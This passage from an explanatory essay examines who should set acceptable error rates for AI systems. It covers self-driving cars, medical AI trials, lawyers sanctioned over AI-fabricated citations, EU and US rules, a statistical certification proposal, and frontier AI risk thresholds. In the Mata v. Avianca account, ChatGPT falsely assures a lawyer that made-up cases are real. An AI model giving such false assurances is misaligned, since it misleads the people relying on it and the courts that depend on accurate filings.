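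The British driving standard has the opposite problem. Most people would probably agree that a self-driving car should drive as well as a careful person, but until somebody decides how often careful people crash, experts with the same crash data could disagree about whether a car passes. Waymo's comparison avoids this by using a measurable baseline, though a lower one than the Act requires.

The medical trials come closest to measuring the outcomes that matter. MASAI counted cancers that appeared after women had been told their screening was clear, and random assignment made it unlikely that the groups differed much in other ways. IDx-DR's trial measured whether the program recognised disease, but not whether fewer patients lost their sight. Trials can measure medical errors directly because these errors are fairly common. Even so, MASAI needed more than 100,000 women to compare rates of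 less than two per 1,000. A trial of catastrophic aircraft failures would need billions of flight hours.

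## Whose risk tolerance should set the limit

Regulators limit the errors of aircraft, self-driving cars and medical devices, but most AI tools have no official limit, so their users decide when a tool is good enough. Some people would keep it that way, with each user testing a system as thoroughly as their own risk tolerance requires and then deciding whether to use it. On this view, a cautious person would run more tests or accept fewer errors than a relaxed one, and neither would need an explanation of how the system works.

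The idea is attractive because people usually know their own work better than a regulator does. A mistake that ruins one person's week may hardly matter to another, and a single strict limit would keep the second person from a tool that suits them. But the argument needs four premises:

- The user bears the harm when the system is wrong.
- The user has the skill and the cases to test it.
- The user can afford the test.
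- The user is free to refuse the system.

### Four users

| | Bears the harm? | Has the skill and cases? | Can afford to test? | Can refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person asking for a recipe | Mostly | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Lawyer filing a brief | Partly, but the client may lose more | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Doctor treating a patient | No, the patient does | Has the skill but few cases | Rarely | Often the hospital decides |
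| Passenger in a driverless car | Yes, along with other road users | No | No | Yes, but pedestrians can't |

The premises fit the person asking for a recipe very well. If the soup is too salty, they eat it themselves, and after a few dinners they know roughly how good the chatbot's recipes are. But even cooking has dangers that this kind of testing misses. If a recipe for home-canned beans gives too short a heating time, the beans can contain the toxin that causes botulism, which nobody can see, smell or taste. Twenty good dinners from other recipes are no evidence that the heating time is safe. The cook may also be feeding other people, such as a guest with a nut allergy, who haven't agreed to the cook's risk tolerance.

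Lawyers can test a research tool on questions they have already answered, and they can look up any case it cites within minutes. But a lawyer with a high tolerance for risk takes many of those risks on other people's behalf. If a lawyer cites a case that doesn't exist, the client may lose, the other side pays someone to search for it, and the judge wastes time on it too.

A doctor may also see too few cases to measure a program's error rate. A family doctor who saw one melanoma a year would need 59 years to show that a program misses fewer than 5% of them, even if the program never missed one.

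A passenger in a driverless car is even worse off. Someone who rides ten miles a day for ten years without a fatal crash has covered only 36,500 miles. The upper confidence bound on the death rate would still be about 8,200 per 100 million miles, roughly 7,500 times the average for American drivers. The passenger's own experience is almost worthless as a test of the car's fatal crash risk, and they can't buy a better test. They can refuse to ride, but a cyclist in the next lane can't opt out of the risk from the car.

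Many other people can't refuse either. A job applicant may not know that software is ranking applications, and an employee may have to use whatever the employer has bought.

### When other people bear the harm

The main argument for letting users choose their own risks is liberty, but John Stuart Mill's classic defence of liberty makes an exception for harm to others. The exception matters in practice because people check less when somebody else bears the consequences of their mistakes.

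A check was worth up to £34.20 to the firm that uses AI to read contracts because the firm itself lost £2,000 from each uncaught error. If customers bear £1,800 of that damage, the firm loses only £200 and a check is worth just £1.80 to it. The firm would then have good reason to refuse to spend £10 on a check, even though the check would save the firm and its customers £34.20 between them.

Giving a veto to everyone who might be harmed would let a single pedestrian forbid all driving, even by humans. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Pedestrians may accept some danger from cars because they also use ambulances, buses and delivery vans. On this view, a user can't set the limit alone, because it has to be one that both the people imposing the risk and the people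 exposed to it could defend.

### The worker's best level of checking

Even within one organisation, people can reasonably disagree about how much checking is worthwhile. Huang and colleagues' delegation model scores each task separately for the worker and the institution. With the paper's default values, getting a task right instead of wrong is worth 14 points to the worker and 26 to the institution. The worker bears the full burden of her effort, while the institution bears only 30% of it, for example through pay.

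As before, the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%, and she redoes a task when she finds a mistake. Her effort on checking, *s*, runs from 0 to 1, and full effort costs her one point. For a worker whose own work on a task costs her 2.5 points, and who can catch two thirds of the AI's mistakes at full effort, the formulas become:

share of mistakes caught: d = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + 2s)

worker's gain from checking: 0.35 × (14 × 0.75 − 2.5) × d − s = 2.8d − s

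institution's gain from checking: 0.35 × (26 × 0.75 − 0.3 × 2.5) × d − 0.3s ≈ 6.56d − 0.3s

Each side does best at a different level of effort:

| | Best for the worker | Best for the institution |
|---|---|---|
| Checking effort | 0.68 | 1 |
| AI mistakes caught | 58% | 67% |
| Correct results | 80.2% | 82.5% |

If she follows her own interest, about 23 more tasks in every thousand go wrong than the institution would like. This can happen even if she is neither lazy nor overconfident, because full effort would leave her about 0.07 points worse off per task, while the institution would gain about 0.49. These values are illustrative, and a real workplace might have a larger gap or none.

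Huang and colleagues consider rewards that could bring the two closer. One is a bonus for each correct result. In this example, the worker would choose full effort only if the bonus were at least about 6.5 points. Unless the institution cut her basic pay to compensate, this would cost it more than 5 points per task to gain half a point. Paying her directly for full checking effort would cost only about 0.07 points.

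The cheaper method requires the employer to see how carefully she checks. A log can record that she opened a document, but not that she read it properly. The software company that tripled its pull requests likewise couldn't tell whether reviewers who approved code without comment had read it properly.

The institution's preferred level of checking isn't necessarily right either. If a hospital loses less from a missed cancer than the patient does, the level that is best for the hospital can be lower than the one that is best for the patient, just as the worker's is lower than the hospital's.

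### Why lawyers can't waive the duty to check

Courts have faced this conflict because lawyers keep filing citations that AI systems made up. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023 over a filing that cited six nonexistent cases. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it answered that they were. The other signed the filing without reading the cases because he trusted his colleague. The judge saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers remain responsible for the accuracy of what they file.

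An English ruling from June 2025 deals with private risk tolerance even more directly. In *Al-Haroun*, a claim for about £89 million, 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The client had done the research himself, partly with AI, and his solicitor had relied on it. The High Court, which decided the case together with *Ayinde*, held that lawyers have a professional duty to check AI research against authoritative sources, including when they rely on someone else's research. The client's willingness to trust the AI did not excuse the solicitor, because lawyers owe a duty to the court as well as to their clients.

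American courts have also become stricter. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case, *Johnson v. Dunn*, after concluding that fines were not deterring people. In September 2025 a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. The court held in that case, *Noland v. Land of the Free*, that the lawyer responsible for a filing must have personally read and verified every citation in it. It also refused to award the other side its legal costs because that side's lawyers hadn't noticed the fabrications.

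The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, is more flexible about work that doesn't go to a court. How much verification it requires depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts doesn't have to read them all if she has already tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. For court filings, the opinion requires lawyers to review the AI's output, including its citations, and correct any errors.

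That difference makes sense because looking up a citation takes minutes and almost always reveals whether the case exists, while reading thousands of contracts could take weeks. A tool that does well in testing can also still put fake citations in many briefs. If it invents 1% of its citations and the errors are independent, a brief with 30 citations has a 26% chance of containing at least one fake.

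The duty still doesn't ensure that lawyers check. By the end of 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed several hundred decisions involving AI-fabricated material, and in many of them, people without a lawyer had submitted it. Checking that a case exists is also not enough, because a real case may not support the argument.

### Shared tests, certificates and liability

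Defenders of user-chosen testing can respond that users can share the work. Suppose 1,000 lawyers each want to test the same tool on 299 questions, and each answer takes ten minutes to mark. Separately, they would spend about 50,000 hours in total, while a bar association could run the test once in about 50 hours and publish the results. Each lawyer could then compare the published error rates with their own tolerance.

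Shared testing still lets people with different needs make different choices, which is the best part of the original idea, and it doesn't depend on the premises about skill and cost. However, lawyers who contribute nothing can still read the results, so voluntary funding may fall short. A published error rate also doesn't stop a user with a high risk tolerance from endangering other people.

A public body could set a minimum standard for certification, and the law could require systems to meet it. Users could then be stricter than the standard but not more lenient. They would still need local tests, because a system can meet the standard on the certifier's cases and fail on theirs. These tests can be fairly small if they only need to detect a serious mismatch, not prove a low error rate. Epic's sepsis model missed 67% of sepsis cases in Michigan, so a test on 20 past sepsis cases there would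 have found about 13 misses on average.

Liability makes whoever chooses the risk pay for the harm. If the contract firm had to compensate its customers in full, the check would again be worth £34.20 to it, and it would pay the £10 without a regulator having to set an error rate. Insurance can add to this pressure, because an insurer that covers many users can see which systems lead to claims, charge more to cover those systems, and require tests before offering cover.

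This only works if the people harmed get compensation. If one customer in four successfully claimed, the firm would expect to lose £650 per uncaught error, and a check would be worth £9.90 to it, so it would still decline the £10 check. Claims may be even rarer in medicine, where many missed diagnoses go unnoticed. A small company may also be unable to pay for a disaster, and money can't compensate someone who has died.

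Legislators have made some compensation claims easier. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car that causes an accident pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. A revised EU product liability directive, which member states must implement by 9 December 2026, covers software, including AI. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. Courts can presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

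Courts still need some idea of how safe a product should have been. A program that misses 5% of melanomas isn't defective merely because it missed one, so liability doesn't completely avoid the question of an acceptable error rate.

### What European and American rules leave open

The EU's AI Act applies its main safety requirements to high-risk systems, including many used in medicine, recruitment and policing. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and maintain it throughout their lifecycle, but it doesn't specify a number. As Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain, "accuracy" here means how well a system performs its intended task, rather than the share of outputs that are correct.

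| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Provider | Manage risks, and test against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance | How much remaining risk is acceptable |
| 13 | Provider | Give deployers the expected accuracy and the metrics behind it | Whether that accuracy is good enough |
| 15 | Provider | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy | What level is appropriate |
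| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor it | How many outputs those people should check |

Article 9 requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", without specifying who decides. In most cases providers assess their own compliance, so they usually make that judgement first. One company could decide that missing 5% of melanomas is acceptable while a competitor accepts 10%, and both could document their reasons. National authorities can challenge those decisions, and courts may eventually clarify the standard.

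The Act relies on harmonised standards to fill in technical details. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing them. A company that follows a standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding legal requirement, but it may comply another way.

Progress has been slow. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists EN 18286, a standard on quality management, as published in 2026, and Digital Policy Alert reports that it took legal effect on 14 October 2026. It covers how a company organises its work. The draft on managing risk, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for comment in May 2026. The draft on accuracy and robustness went out earlier, and ISS, the Serbian standards institute, closed its comment period in January 2026.

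Even a finished accuracy standard probably won't set an error limit. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to cover how companies choose, measure and document their metrics instead, because standards bodies usually avoid hard ethical questions and the uses of AI vary too much for a single limit. The Act also asks the European Commission to encourage accuracy benchmarks, but the researchers found it unclear whether anyone was developing them.

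How these bodies work matters because their choices can affect people who never see the drafts. To save time, CEN and CENELEC may skip the usual final vote on an AI standard if the comment stage ends in approval. Any remaining comments then have to wait for the next version, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The European Ombudsman has since asked the Commission to be more open about the process (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

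An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the standards were late. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. These dates don't depend on the standards being ready, so companies may have to show "appropriate" accuracy before an accuracy standard exists.

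Systems on the market before those dates fall under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly. A mole-checking program on sale in July 2028 could remain exempt from those rules for years, though it would still have to comply with medical device law.

The United States leaves even more to the organisation. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 that "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so organisations that follow it have to decide for themselves how much risk to accept. NIST says tolerance depends on the context and on any laws or industry norms that apply.

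An AI that replaces a doctor needs a different error limit from one that assists a doctor, which is a good reason not to set a universal number. But the need for different limits doesn't show that providers should choose them.

### A public limit with a statistical certificate

In *Bounding the Black Box* (April 2026), Levy and Perl propose that a public authority, rather than the provider, set the highest acceptable probability of failure, *δ*, before anyone tests the system. The authority would also define *ε*, the range of input variation the system must handle, such as glare or scratches on a camera lens. They compare this to a speed limit, which implicitly accepts some deaths in return for mobility.

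The developer would then use two existing statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to show that the system meets the limit:

1. The tester takes an input that the system classifies correctly, such as a picture of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies within the range *ε*.
2. For each copy, the tester records how much confidence the system gives to its highest-scoring wrong answer.
3. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), or a mathematical transformation makes them do so, RoMA uses the curve to estimate how often a wrong answer would win.
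4. gRoMA repeats this for many pictures of pedestrians, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.
5. The system passes if the resulting upper bound is no higher than *δ*.

The tester doesn't need to see inside the system and can repeat the procedure after every update. In trials on small aviation networks, where researchers could calculate the exact answer, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of that answer and took under 16 minutes instead of hours.

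The method's power and its main weakness both come from assuming that scores follow a normal distribution. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 altered copies and none causes an error. From the count alone, the tester could put an upper bound of about 0.3% on the error rate. Using a normal distribution, the tester could calculate a rate of one in a billion if the score needed for an error were six standard deviations above the average. Almost all of the extra certainty comes from assuming that the distribution keeps its shape far beyond any score in the sample.

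A statistical test can check whether the 1,000 scores fit a bell curve, but it can't check extremes missing from the sample. If one altered copy in a million caused an error for some unusual reason, the sample would have only a 0.1% chance of including one. The certificate could then give a failure rate a thousand times too low. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness.

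The assumption often fails for language models. When researchers replaced random characters in sentences to imitate typing errors, the scores frequently did not follow a normal distribution, even after the transformation. RoMA's estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true values, but Levy and Perl accept that the formal guarantee no longer holds. An error of that size would be tolerable if the limit were 5%, but it is 1.7 million times as large as a limit of one in a billion.

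One of their remedies is to narrow or redefine *ε* until the scores follow the curve. The certificate could then easily end up covering conditions that suit the statistics instead of those users meet. An authority would have to stop developers from choosing the range after seeing the results.

The method also starts only from inputs the system gets right. A camera that failed to recognise 5% of pedestrians in normal conditions could still earn an excellent score on the other 95%. The certificate would measure how stable the correct answers are, so a regulator would need a separate limit on ordinary errors.

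Levy and Perl illustrate the proposal with an automatic braking system and aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, but they report no test data. The sampling margin alone would make that limit impractical. The formula they cite requires more than 2 × 10¹⁸ pictures to show a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, even if the estimated failure rate is zero. Testing that many pictures would take over 70,000 years at a million pictures a second.

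Levy and Perl's proposal to set the limit before testing doesn't depend on these tools. An authority could, for example, publish a limit of 5% on missed melanomas and require an ordinary test with an upper confidence bound. The public could object to the limit before the product went on sale, and the company couldn't adjust it to fit its results. They want public deliberation but don't otherwise specify how the authority should reach its decision. They suggest that international standards bodies turn the agreed limits into technical standards, which would work only if somebody else had already settled the ethical question.

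### Capability thresholds at frontier AI companies

The companies that develop frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) mostly set their own limits for catastrophic risks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*).

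Most of the resulting policies rely on capability thresholds. A company might decide that it needs stronger safeguards once a model can substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this approach with that of older industries, which limit the probability of harm. Britain's nuclear regulator, for example, treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

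The danger from a model that can help make weapons depends on the model's capabilities, how many people want to make such weapons, what else they need and how well the safeguards work. If the number of determined attackers doubled, the expected harm could double while the model's test results stayed the same.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria. No company expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, or documented how it had set that tolerance. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but didn't state what probability of such harm it would accept. Other policies used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful".

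Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%. The standard was demanding, and some of the same researchers had helped develop it. The scores measure companies' written policies rather than their actions, and some companies have since revised those policies. The missing probabilities are a more serious criticism than the low scores, because outsiders can't judge whether a company's safeguards are sufficient without knowing what level of risk the safeguards are meant to achieve.

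Some companies also judge marginal risk, the risk their model adds to what already exists. This is reasonable for a single decision, since withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is freely available. But Ziosi and colleagues warn that the baseline can keep moving. If ten successive releases each raised the existing risk by 10%, every company could call its contribution small while the total rose to about 2.6 times its original level.

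Governments have started to give these policies legal force without setting the limits themselves. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating it, so a framework with fewer commitments is easier to comply with. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further by requiring risk acceptance criteria with a safety margin, but developers still propose the criteria.

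Özcan writes in *Establishing AI risk thresholds* that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in the nuclear, food, drug and aviation industries. Raman and colleagues want companies and governments to set AI thresholds together with outside experts and other affected groups, to leave wide margins for uncertainty, and to accept "good, not perfect" thresholds rather than wait for better data. Ziosi and colleagues describe proposals to keep capability thresholds but base them on explicit estimates of harm.

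For example, suppose a government will tolerate at most a one-in-1,000 chance per year that a model enables an attack that would otherwise have failed. If analysts expect 20 groups a year to attempt an attack with the model's help, the model may raise each group's chance of success by no more than 0.005 percentage points. No experiment could measure such a small change directly, so testers would have to study the separate steps of an attack and estimate how much the model helps with each. The company would then set its capability threshold where the estimated increase, plus a safety margin, reached the limit.

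The figure of 20 groups could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and a precise-looking calculation might hide that. Capability tests at least measure something that exists today. But if a company publishes both numbers, intelligence agencies and independent researchers can argue about whether 20 is too low, and the public can argue about whether one in 1,000 is too high. They can't do either if the only published limit is "meaningful uplift".
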